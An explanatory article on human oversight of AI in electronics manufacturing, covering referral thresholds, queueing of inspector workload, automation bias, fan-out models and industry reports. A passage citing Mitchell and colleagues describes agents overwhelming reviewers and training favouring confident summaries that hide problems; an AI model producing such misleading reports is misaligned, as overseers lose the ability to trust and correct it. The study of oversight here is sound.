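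The experiment had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the score alone helped or hurt the workers. It was also short, and the share of defective boards was higher than these workers would normally see. The AI dates from 2021, when the researchers ran the test. A more accurate model would make fewer errors for workers to catch but leave them just as many chances to overrule it wrongly.

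### Judging the cases the model is unsure of

The Siemens workers took about five seconds per image. At that pace, an inspector who approved every verdict on one of the plant's lines would have one second to spare on each board, all day. The usual alternative is to let the model decide clear cases and refer the rest to a person. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes such a design for visual inspection. The inspector may also get an anomaly map, a heatmap that suggests where the defect is.

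At the electronics plant, the model might give each board a probability of being defective. The line passes boards below 0.02, scraps those above 0.98 and sends the rest to the inspector. The engineer who sets these two thresholds also determines the inspector's workload, because widening the range between them sends more boards for inspection.

Thresholds work as intended only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often boards are defective. About nine in ten boards with a score of 0.9, for example, should be defective. Rožanec and colleagues warn that scores from different models have different distributions, so the same score can mean different things. If the plant installs a new model whose scores are closer to 0 and 1 but keeps the old thresholds, it will refer fewer boards to a person, even if the new model makes just as many mistakes.

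Calibration doesn't solve unfamiliar defects. A model trained on missing and crooked components may pass with high confidence a board that has a fault its training images never included, and the inspector will not see that board. One safeguard is to send her a random sample of the boards that the model passed. Sampling one in a hundred would add about six boards an hour from each line and give the plant an estimate of how many defects get through.

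### Labelling data that retrain the model

A model needs labelled examples to learn from, and a person's time is often the most expensive part of making them. Active learning reduces the number of labels by choosing which images a person should look at. The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, which uses this rule:

uncertainty = 1 − probability of the most likely label

The system sends the inspector the image with the highest uncertainty to label. Suppose the model gives three boards a 3, 48 and 85 percent probability of being defective. The most likely labels are "good" (97 percent), "good" (52 percent) and "defective" (85 percent). Subtracting these probabilities from 1 gives uncertainties of 0.03, 0.48 and 0.15, so the inspector labels the second board. With two possible labels, the system always picks the image whose probability of a defect is closest to 50 percent.

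Engineers train the model on a small labelled set, then have it score a large pool of unlabelled images. The inspector labels the images with the most uncertain predictions, the engineers retrain the model with them, and the cycle repeats until new labels no longer improve results on a separate test set.

Choosing which images a person should label by the model's uncertainty alone can waste that person's time. If a misaligned printer produces 50 similar boards, all 50 may be at the top of the labelling list, although one or two labels would teach the model most of what it could learn from them. Rožanec and colleagues cite a proposal by Wu and others to consider how informative an image is, how many other images resemble it, and how varied the chosen images are as a group.

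The inspector may give the same answer whether she is judging a referred board or labelling its image. But a wrong label can do more damage than a wrong verdict, which affects only one board, because the label changes the model used to check every later board. A referred board waits until she judges it, whereas production continues with the old model if she leaves an image unlabelled.

Rožanec and colleagues report results from STAR, an EU-funded project that used images of shaver parts and toothbrush shafts from Philips and of car air vents from the Portuguese company Iber-Oleff. Active learning reduced the labelling needed, by an amount that depended on the images, the task and the selection method. People labelled less accurately over time, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

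In an earlier test, described in *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments*, Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues (2021) used 400 Philips product images, half of them showing defects. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of human help: labelling more images, and selecting difficult ones for extra training. They report that even this basic help notably improved the model. But they simulated the help with images that were already labelled, so the test showed the value of correct labels and not whether an inspector at the end of a shift would supply them.

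### Showing a robot what to do

Labels are a poor way to teach a robot a movement, because an experienced worker who can plug a flexible cable into a socket may not be able to explain exactly how hard she pushes or when she turns her wrist. In imitation learning, she demonstrates the task, for example by guiding the robot's arm, operating it remotely or wearing motion sensors. The system records what the robot sensed and what she did at each moment. It uses these pairs to learn a policy, a rule that produces an action for each situation.

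Then the robot tries the task itself. A small error can move its arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement may be worse. If the worker takes over then and guides the arm back, her correction adds an example of the situation that the first demonstrations lacked.

*Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three human roles in this training. An operator demonstrates the task or adjusts the algorithm's settings. A collaborator works beside the robot and gives feedback during joint actions. A supervisor watches the robot practise and scores its performance. These scores are useful in reinforcement learning, where the robot tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward.

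Operators used to dominate the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, but supervisors have become much more common since 2021. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of teaching long tasks through demonstration and partly to the spread of reinforcement learning. This shift in published research may not match what factories do. The title "supervisor" can mislead, because this person is in the training loop. She supervises the robot's practice, and the robot needs her scores to learn. Scoring takes less effort than demonstrating but provides less information, since a score of 2 out of 10 doesn't identify which movement went wrong.

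### When should the person hand over?

An expert may contribute a great deal at the start of a job and very little at the end. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a game about making computer chips. The researchers work for Lam Research, a supplier of chipmaking equipment. Players used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film. To give the hole the right shape, they looked for a recipe, or combination of 11 settings such as pressure, power and gas flow.

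A simulator replaced the real wafers and returned six measurements and a picture for each recipe. Based on actual costs, each recipe cost $1,000 to try, and each batch added another $1,000. The aim was to reach the target at the lowest cost. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003 percent chance of success.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three senior and three junior, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The researchers also ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each. This method uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next experiment, then updates the model. The algorithms had no knowledge of plasma and started with 32 random recipes, which alone cost at least $32,000 at the game's prices. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's.

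In a second set of runs, the best engineer started the job. An algorithm then received the engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search, and finished alone. Kanarik and colleagues tried five handover points, from A (the earliest) to E (the latest). At A, even the most successful algorithm beat the engineer's cost in only 43 percent of runs. At C, the best algorithm had a median total cost of $52,000, including the engineer's share. With later handovers the cost rose again, because the engineer spent money on fine-tuning experiments that the algorithm would have chosen better.

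So the engineer was worth having in the loop while the search was wide open, but added cost once it had narrowed. Engineers may find it hard to stay out after that, though. In 95 percent of their recipes, they changed only one or two settings at a time so that they could reason about the effects. The algorithms changed many at once without explanation, and some of their experiments looked like steps backwards. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers would have to resist intervening, with no guarantee that the algorithm will succeed.

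The result comes from a simulation of one process, and the $52,000 from one engineer's data. The researchers found the best handover point by trying all five. A real engineer would have to choose one in advance, and the researchers leave open how to do that. They expect that algorithms with built-in knowledge of the process could take over earlier. Later deep-learning projects, including *EPreNet*, have moved some way towards this by predicting the shape of an etched feature from the process settings or earlier measurements. An algorithm that started with a good prediction would waste less money on random recipes and might need the engineer for less time. For chip etching, the 2023 result is therefore better evidence that a handover point exists than of where it is today.

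### How many cases can one inspector handle?

On the assembly line, the inspector's hours set a limit that is easier to calculate. An inspector who takes an average of one minute per case can clear 60 an hour. If the model refers 5 percent of one line's 600 boards an hour, she receives 30 cases an hour and is busy half the time.

Boards still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. The simplest queue model, known as M/M/1, gives the average time from referral to decision:

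average time = 1 ÷ (cases she can clear per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

If an inspector can check 60 boards an hour and the model refers 30, each board takes an average of 1/30 of an hour, or two minutes, with one minute spent waiting and one on the inspection. The delay rises faster and faster as the model refers more boards.

| Share of boards referred | Cases per hour | Share of time the inspector is busy | Average time to a decision | Average cases waiting or under inspection |
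|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 8% | 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 9% | 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5% | 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 10% | 60 | 100% | No stable average | Grows without limit |

At 10 percent, she can clear exactly as many cases as arrive on average, but the queue still grows over time because she can't recover the time she loses in quiet spells and has no spare capacity to catch up after busy ones. At 12 percent, it would grow by an average of 12 cases an hour even if she were never idle.

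The model makes several assumptions:

- Boards arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate.
- Inspection times vary widely, following an exponential distribution, in which many cases are quick and a few take very long.
- One inspector works without breaks and takes one board at a time, in order of arrival.
- The rack has unlimited space, and no board leaves it without a decision.
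- The averages describe a long period of steady running, not the first minutes of a shift.

Some of these are pessimistic. If every inspection took exactly one minute, the average at 9 percent would be 5.5 minutes instead of 10, but the limit would still be 10 percent.

Assuming that cases arrive independently is much too optimistic for a factory. Suppose a solder-paste printer goes out of alignment for five minutes and the model refers all 50 boards from that period. The inspector clears about five of them as they arrive. After the fault ends, normal referrals keep coming, so she can reduce the backlog by only 30 boards an hour and needs about an hour and a half to clear the other 45. If the rack has room for only 20 boards, the plant has to stop the line or release boards that no one has checked. A referral rate that looks safe on average can therefore overload the inspector during a fault,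 when her judgement matters most.

### When approval becomes routine

A long queue is at least visible, but the inspector can make it disappear by working faster. At a referral rate of 9 percent, cutting her average time per case from 60 seconds to 40 raises her capacity to 90 cases an hour and reduces the average delay from 10 minutes to 1 minute 40 seconds. Every production figure improves, but none of them shows whether she still examines the boards.

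Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. It differs from the lapses of attention that affect people who monitor running machines. An inspector at an approval gate acts on every case, but she may come to do so by reflex. Anchoring can have a similar effect even when she tries to be careful, because once she has seen the system recommend "scrap", she looks for reasons to agree.

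Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make both problems worse. An agent may ask for permission many times as it plans and carries out a series of steps. Users then develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than a person can read them. They also argue that long use of such systems weakens the skills a reviewer needs.

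At the electronics plant, an inspector who approves a "scrap" verdict is judging one board, which she can hold in her hand. But an industrial agent, software that pursues a production goal by planning and acting through factory systems, might give the planner a plan with 40 changes to the schedule of all eight lines. If she has to approve each change separately, she will probably start approving them without checking, but if she approves a single summary, she may miss the one change that leaves line 6 without components.

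Industrial systems built on language models do not yet give such a planner much help. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a 2026 scoping review by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, found that many of these systems had only minimal means of estimating uncertainty, verifying outputs or allowing human oversight in real time. A system that cannot estimate its own uncertainty cannot refer the right cases to a person. The review also mentions models that invent information in high-precision work such as aerospace manufacturing, and models that are overconfident when the context is unclear.

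The review uses "human in the loop" for the explicit and continuous involvement of people in perception, decisions and control, whether in planning, monitoring, supervision, validation or work with robots. This definition is so broad that a study can meet it without an approval gate. The reviewers propose that people define goals, judge context and provide ethical oversight, while machines handle prediction and large-scale optimisation. Their structure has separate modules for human involvement and verification, but they describe it as a guide for future research, not a validated design.

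Mitchell and colleagues also describe a longer-term risk. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it in further training. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training can favour those summaries over ones that would have revealed a problem. Something similar could happen in camera inspection if the plant retrains its model on the inspector's verdicts after she has been agreeing with the model by reflex. The training data would then include the model's own mistakes, labelled as correct.

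Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiments. Much of the evidence it cites comes from programming, writing and other office work, including users' own accounts. The Siemens experiment seems to point the other way, because its workers lost more by distrusting the AI than by following it, although two of them approved all 200 boards. But the settings were very different. The Siemens workers used the AI for at most 35 minutes and were not told how accurate its score was. An inspector who has watched the same model be right for six months may well behave differently, and the experiment cannot show how.

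An approval rate can't show whether an inspector is still checking the model's recommendations carefully. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, an inspector who agrees with it in 98 percent of cases may be checking every board or hardly checking at all. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest inserting known errors among the recommendations. If the factory adds ten defective boards to the queue each week, all marked "pass", and the inspector catches only four, she needs a break, more time or a different task. Managers could also look for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. But these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and a manager could use them to judge individuals instead of improving the system.

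### Do people and AI decide better together?

The most extensive evidence on this question comes from a review that Wilson and colleagues cite, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers many kinds of work besides manufacturing. It analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare accuracy on X-rays with accuracy on hotel reviews.

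| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
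| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People performed better with AI help than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Inspection is a choice between fixed options, and combinations lost performance on that type of task.

Two of the experiments, by Cabrera and others, show how this can happen. Both used the same design and an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People identifying fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, as a factory's inspection model becomes more accurate than the inspector, she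 becomes less able to tell which of its results to overrule.

In more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at an approval gate. The finding is therefore weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. It also covers only performance in the experiment, which isn't enough to determine which decisions need a gate. A plant may keep one because the law requires it or because a mistake could injure somebody.

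A newer analysis of the same studies gives a more hopeful interpretation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the typical experiment had a single session, no practice, about 30 cases and no feedback on which answers were right, so people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while without it they tended to do worse (−0.17), though neither figure differs reliably from zero. No study had tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so some other difference between the studies could explain the gap.

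### Sending fewer cases

Selective referral most directly addresses both the queue and the fatigue. An inspector who sees 30 boards an hour has more time for each than one who sees 600, and more reason to expect a difficult case. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend giving AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. But only three of their 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain.

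Those three experiments divided tasks into parts, which is not quite the same as referring uncertain cases. Kanarik's game offers some indirect support for referral, since the engineer and the algorithm did best when each worked alone on the stage that suited them. The case for referral rests mainly on the arithmetic of the queue and on how well the model identifies uncertain cases. Referral also slows the inspector's decisions, because she sees only the boards that the model could not classify confidently. If her average rises from 60 to 90 seconds, her capacity falls to 40 cases an hour, and the referral rate has to stay below 7 percent.

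### Explaining the recommendation

The Siemens experiment is the best evidence here that explanations help in a factory. Heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points without slowing them down. Of the workers who had heatmaps, 73 percent did better than the AI alone. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 86.4 percent for those without them. However, the AI made only about five errors on the images, so this last comparison depends on very few boards.

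Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for the AI alone. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 57.7 percent for those without. The heatmaps helped because radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct answers, but they also seem to have made its wrong answers more convincing.

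The difference may arise because a worker can check a heatmap against the circuit board. If the heatmap highlights a place where a component should be, she can compare that place with the reference picture and see whether the component is missing. A second look at an X-ray is less likely to settle what a shadow is. Mitchell and colleagues point out more generally that an explanation can itself be wrong or become another anchor for the person's judgement.

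Explanations made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, but Berger and colleagues found that this average combined two opposite patterns. When explanations came without feedback, the human and AI together performed clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When explanations came with feedback, the combination performed better (0.30), although this estimate comes from only 24 results and its range includes zero.

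A factory has an advantage here because it can often find out who was right. A later electrical test will show whether a board the inspector released works. But the plant doesn't normally test boards she has scrapped, so she would learn about the bad boards she released but not the good ones she scrapped. To give her feedback on both kinds of mistake, the plant would have to test a sample of the scrap.

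### Deciding before seeing the advice

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before the system shows its recommendation, so that an inspector, for example, can't be anchored by it. This also leaves a record of where the reviewer and the system disagreed. A milder version lets reviewers choose whether and when to see the AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from earlier research, and they note early evidence that people may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI.

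Independent judgements are valuable because two judges who make different mistakes can catch each other's. Suppose that, among the referred boards, the model would miss 7 percent of the defective ones and the inspector 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.7 percent (0.07 × 0.10). The plant could release the boards that both pass and send the rest for an electrical test, though this would mean testing more good boards. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a faint crack is hard for both to detect. If the inspector looks at the model's score first, her mistakes become more like the model's, and much of the benefit disappears.

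According to Berger and colleagues, this advantage is well documented where a formula combines separate human and AI judgements. That evidence is stronger than the evidence for selective referral, but it does not cover the usual approval gate, where the inspector makes the final decision and can change her mind after seeing the recommendation.

If recording her own verdict first adds 30 seconds to each one-minute case, the inspector can clear 40 cases an hour instead of 60. At a referral rate of 5 percent, the average time to a decision rises from two minutes to six, and at 9 percent she can no longer keep up. The plant could ask for an independent verdict on only one referred board in ten, chosen at random, which would add an average of three seconds per case. Anchoring could still affect most of her decisions, but the sample would show how often she agrees with the model when she hasn't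 seen its recommendation.

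## How does one person supervise many automated lines?

A technician on the loop can supervise several lines because each one runs without her most of the time. At the electronics plant, one technician watches all eight lines from a single screen. Whether she could take on more depends on how long a line runs before it needs attention, how long she spends on it, and how often a second line needs attention before she has finished with the first.

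### The work cycle

Sheridan's five functions cover a supervisor's whole job, including planning before a shift and learning after it. While the lines are running, she handles each problem in a shorter cycle: scan, notice, diagnose, intervene and hand back control.

Suppose she is scanning the lines in turn and notices that line 3's defect rate has risen from 1 to 4 percent. The camera images show solder slightly too far left on every board. She diagnoses a fault in the printer, since the oven could not shift the paste that way. She intervenes by pausing the printer and realigning its stencil, the metal sheet that determines where the paste goes. Then she checks the first few boards and hands the line back to automatic control.

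A supervisor can easily neglect to hand back control. If she slowed line 3 to 500 boards an hour while looking for the fault and forgot to restore the speed, the scheduler would keep planning for 600.

Scanning takes longer with every line she adds. At 30 seconds per line, checking eight lines takes four minutes. A fault that begins at a random moment goes unseen for two minutes on average, long enough for the line to make 20 boards. With sixteen lines, the delay and the number of boards both double, even if she never has to leave the screen to fix anything.

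### Displays, alarms and digital twins

A control-room display shortens the supervisor's round by showing all the lines on one overview, with details a click away. It helps most if it shows departures from the plan, because "Line 3: 40 boards behind" is easier to interpret than a count of boards made since six o'clock.

Alarms alert the supervisor to faults that somebody anticipated, so she doesn't have to watch for them herself. Each alarm needs a priority based on how bad the consequences are and how soon she has to act. A feeder that will run out of capacitors in 20 minutes gets a low priority. A misaligned printer ranks higher because it spoils ten boards a minute. A conveyor jam inside a hot oven ranks highest because it can start a fire. Priorities stop helping when too many alarms have top priority, or when a single fault sets off more alarms than anyone can read.

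A digital twin is a model of the plant kept up to date with live measurements. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights article produced in partnership with the industrial software company AVEVA, points out that signs of deterioration in a plant are often barely perceptible. A twin can reveal some of them. Suppose an oven zone normally needs 60 percent power to hold 245 °C and now needs 68 percent. A temperature alarm does not sound because the temperature is on target, but the measured power no longer matches the twin's prediction, and a fan may be failing. The technician can also test a remedy on the twin, such as moving line 3's order to line 7, before changing the real plant.

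She then depends on the twin being right. Sadeqi Bajestani, Kim and colleagues, in *Self-X-based secure human-cyber-physical system (SSHCPS) for autonomous manufacturing*, repeat a warning from earlier work that an attacker who manipulated a twin's simulation data could cause a factory to make defective products. They propose an architecture that connects the twin to the physical plant, a cybersecurity module and a human-involvement module that lets operators override the system manually. The design is conceptual, and they illustrate it with possible applications rather than a working factory.

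### A veto or a stop

In management by exception, a person acts only when the system reports or shows a deviation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, use the term more narrowly, to mean that the software announces what it is about to do and gives the person a limited time to veto it. They tested this in a simulation of unmanned aircraft, where the system armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

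A veto within a time window can prevent an action, while a right to stop the system at any moment can only interrupt one that is already under way. Suppose the plant's scheduler gives ten minutes' notice before switching line 5 to another product. If the technician vetoes the change in time, nothing needs undoing. If she is away from the screen for those ten minutes, she loses the veto. She can still stop the changeover after it begins, but by then the line may have unloaded the old components.

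The veto window also delays action. Ten minutes' notice hardly matters to a schedule, but if the software had to wait that long before pausing a misaligned printer, the line would make another 100 bad boards. Veto windows therefore suit slow decisions that are hard to reverse. A right to stop works better when decisions are fast and their effects are small or easy to undo. Stopping also has to leave the plant in a safe condition. If a stop button halts an oven's conveyor but leaves the heaters on, it can ruin every board inside.

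### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person then spends on it. The two give the share of her time that one robot demands:

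attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Suppose a line at the electronics plant runs for 60 minutes on average before it needs the technician, and each call takes her 5 minutes. The line demands 5 ÷ 65, or one-thirteenth, of her time, so she can look after 13. Olsen and Goodrich call this number fan-out. The same formula in a more convenient form is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

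Here that is 60 ÷ 5 + 1 = 13. Twelve lines run while she works on the thirteenth.

Olsen and Goodrich warn against increasing neglect time for its own sake, because a slower robot can also go longer without attention. If the plant ran its lines at half speed and each needed attention only every two hours, fan-out would rise to 25, but those 25 lines would make fewer boards than 13 at full speed. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, since the person has to remember what each one was doing. When the technician turns to line 6, she spends part of her five minutes recalling which product it is making.

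Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine, because someone who distrusts a robot intervenes sooner. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time its supervisor believes it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the overestimate grew with the gap between the believed and actual times. If the technician checks each line after 30 minutes when it could run for 60, the ordinary formula gives 7 lines instead of 13.

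Cummings and Mitchell found another reason for overestimates, which is that machines wait. They added the waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft with one of four versions of the software. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds for the operator to notice a problem. Including these delays cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 percent with the timed veto, the most automated version, and by up to 67 percent with the others. Operators struggled most with a version that recommended changes to the schedule, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the aircraft. With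 only three people per version, these percentages are rough, and a factory's would be different.

### The machine interference model

People studied this problem in factories long before there were robots to supervise. When one worker tends several machines, a second machine may stop while the worker is repairing the first, and it then has to wait. This delay, called interference, limited the output of weavers who tended many looms. Jones's master's thesis, *Wage Incentive Payment for Multiple Machine Assignments* (1949), includes interference curves, tested in the textile industry, for groups of up to 100 machines.

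In the basic model, one attendant serves *N* machines, and a machine that needs attention stays stopped until she has dealt with it, as under jidoka. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter on queueing models of production, derives the result for exponential running and repair times. With exponential running times, a machine is equally likely to stop in the next minute however long it has been running.

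Let *p*(*k*) be the share of time in which exactly *k* lines are running. The number rises from *k* − 1 to *k* when the technician finishes a repair, which she does at a rate of 1/5 per minute. It falls from *k* to *k* − 1 when one of the *k* running lines stops, at a rate of *k*/60 per minute. Over a long period the rises and falls must balance:

*p*(*k* − 1) × 1/5 = *p*(*k*) × *k*/60

which gives

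*p*(*k*) = *p*(*k* − 1) × 12/*k*

For eight lines, if the state with none running has a weight of 1, the state with one running has a weight of 12 and the state with two has a weight of 12 × 12/2 = 72. The weights for three to eight running lines are 288, 864, 2,074, 4,147, 7,109 and 10,664. All the weights add up to about 25,230, so all eight lines are running at once 10,664 ÷ 25,230 = 42 percent of the time, and the technician is busy for the other 58 percent.

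If she made repairs nonstop, she would complete 12 an hour. She spends 57.7 percent of her time on them (the unrounded figure), so she completes 6.93. Each repair gives a line another hour of running on average, so an average of 6.93 lines are running at any time, or 86.6 percent of the eight.

| Lines per technician | Average number running | Share running | Technician busy | Average wait before she starts |
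|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 92.3% | 8% | None |
| 4 | 3.6 | 90.5% | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 | 6.9 | 86.6% | 58% | 4.3 minutes |
| 10 | 8.4 | 83.8% | 70% | 6.6 minutes |
| 13 | 10.1 | 78.0% | 85% | 11.9 minutes |
| 16 | 11.3 | 70.5% | 94% | 20.1 minutes |

If no line had to wait, each would run for 60 minutes out of every 65, or 92.3 percent of the time. With eight lines, the plant loses about 270 boards an hour to waiting, in addition to those lost during repairs. Going from 13 lines to 16 adds only about one running line.

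### Why the models disagree

Fan-out gives 13 lines per technician, but the interference model has only 78 percent of those lines running, even though both use 60 minutes of running between calls and 5 minutes per call. Fan-out assumes that each line needs the technician just as she finishes with the previous one. Thirteen calls then fill 65 minutes exactly, so no line waits and she never rests. In the interference model, calls bunch up and, as in the inspector's queue, idle time in quiet spells can't clear the queues that form in busy ones. About ten of the 13 lines are running, one is usually under repair and two are waiting.

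*Machine-repairmen problem* also gives two ceilings on output. One technician can keep no more than 12 lines running on average, because she completes at most 12 repairs an hour, and no line can run more than 92.3 percent of the time, even if she is always free to repair it. For these numbers, the two ceilings meet at exactly 13 lines, where the output predicted by the interference model falls furthest below them. Fan-out therefore marks the point beyond which extra lines must wait even under perfect timing, so a plant that assigned each technician that many lines would have no slack.

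The right number of lines depends on the cost of a stopped line compared with a technician's wages, but two rough checks suggest fewer than 13. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed much worse, which would put the limit at ten lines. Their version of fan-out, with the 4.3-minute wait for eight lines, gives 60 ÷ 9.3 + 1, or about 7.5. Neither check includes the time she spends scanning or any delay in noticing faults.

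A second technician helps more if the two share all the lines. With sixteen lines and two technicians, 86.6 percent of the lines run if each looks after her own eight, and 89.7 percent if whoever is free takes the next call. *Machine-repairmen problem* gives an example with 60 machines and 10 repairers, where complete sharing raises output from 35.3 to 39.7 parts a day. The gain assumes that everyone can repair every machine equally fast.

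The exponential assumption has a limited effect on the results. More regular running times leave the averages unchanged as long as repair times stay exponential, though more regular repairs would shorten the waits. The assumption that lines stop independently is again the bigger problem, because one late delivery to the shared component store can stop five lines together. The average wait would then be far longer than the table shows.

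In the model with eight lines, if the technician is repairing a line when the scheduler announces a change and looks at the screen only after she has finished, she will miss a 30-second veto window about 52 percent of the time. She will miss a ten-minute window about 8 percent of the time, provided she reads the announcement before going to the next stopped line.

### How far have factories moved from in to on the loop?

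Industry's accounts of this move differ from those in the research literature. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* cites a study, based on interviews and a review of 60 papers, that found systematic gaps between academics' descriptions of trust, oversight and control and industrial experts' experience of them. Many of the recent industry accounts come from companies that sell the software, so their caution is more informative than their optimism.

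In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford, an executive at the automation company Honeywell, says that a copilot advises an operator, while an industrial agent carries out approved actions and checks the result, so the operator's work shifts to supervision and exceptions. Jung (2025), chief executive of Bosch Connected Industry, makes a similar case in *Factory 2030 runs on more than code* under the heading "Human on the loop, by design", but his examples mix two roles. A supervisor is on the loop when an agent reshuffles shifts and reassigns workers by itself, whereas an operator is in the loop when an agent presents options and she chooses between them. Jung also reports that a single agent saves around €1 million a year per plant, but doesn't explain how the savings were measured.

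Business Standard's *AI and humans are bonding with machines in the factory* quotes a World Economic Forum report that describes a move to "continuous, human-orchestrated operations". The article's two company examples are more modest, as both keep people in the loop. At ACG, a pharmaceutical firm in Mumbai, a model recommends machine settings and operators enter them. At Schneider Electric, operators verify and improve the AI's suggestions.

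Some vendors say factories aren't ready for autonomous AI agents. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by the software company HighByte, describes the company's agent for setting up factory data, which has manual, assisted and autonomous modes. HighByte's customers use the assisted mode, in which an operator accepts or rejects each change. The company's chief technology officer said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* likewise reports that agents mostly coordinate work around machines, for example by choosing which technician to send, and that their use in production is still limited.

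The most systematic evidence comes from outside the factory. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in telecommunications, defence, banking and other software-dependent industries. Keeping people in the loop was the universal default. Interviewees widely expected to move people onto the loop, but few had done so. One bank's policy required a human in the loop, and in defence, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions.

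### What do they require first?

Ford would start an agent on repetitive work that has plenty of data and a well-defined procedure, such as shift handovers or routine start-ups. Fixed engineering limits must constrain the agent's actions regardless of its reasoning. It should have restricted access to the plant's networks and perform well on a digital twin or training simulator before it gets any authority over production. He would automate a low-risk logbook entry but require a person's authorisation for a change to a critical process. People would also handle emergencies and unfamiliar situations. Once the agent is running, he would track the operators too, including their response times and how many systems each one supervises.

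An agent also needs a threshold for when to stop and ask the operator. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (2026), from the supply-management association ISM, warns that operators wave alerts through unread if the agent hands decisions back too readily. An agent that rarely does so keeps acting after conditions no longer match its training, and the error shows up later as scrap or a missed order. According to the article, most companies still choose between approving everything and approving nothing. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Real Bottleneck in Agentic AI Is Not the Model* cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three in four manufacturers planned to deploy such agents within two years, but only one in five had a model equipped to do it reliably.

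Several of these accounts favor giving an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. One interviewee, a consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then gradually taken out of it as confidence grew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents in general. Developers would match approval requirements to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relax them when the agent's performance justifies it.

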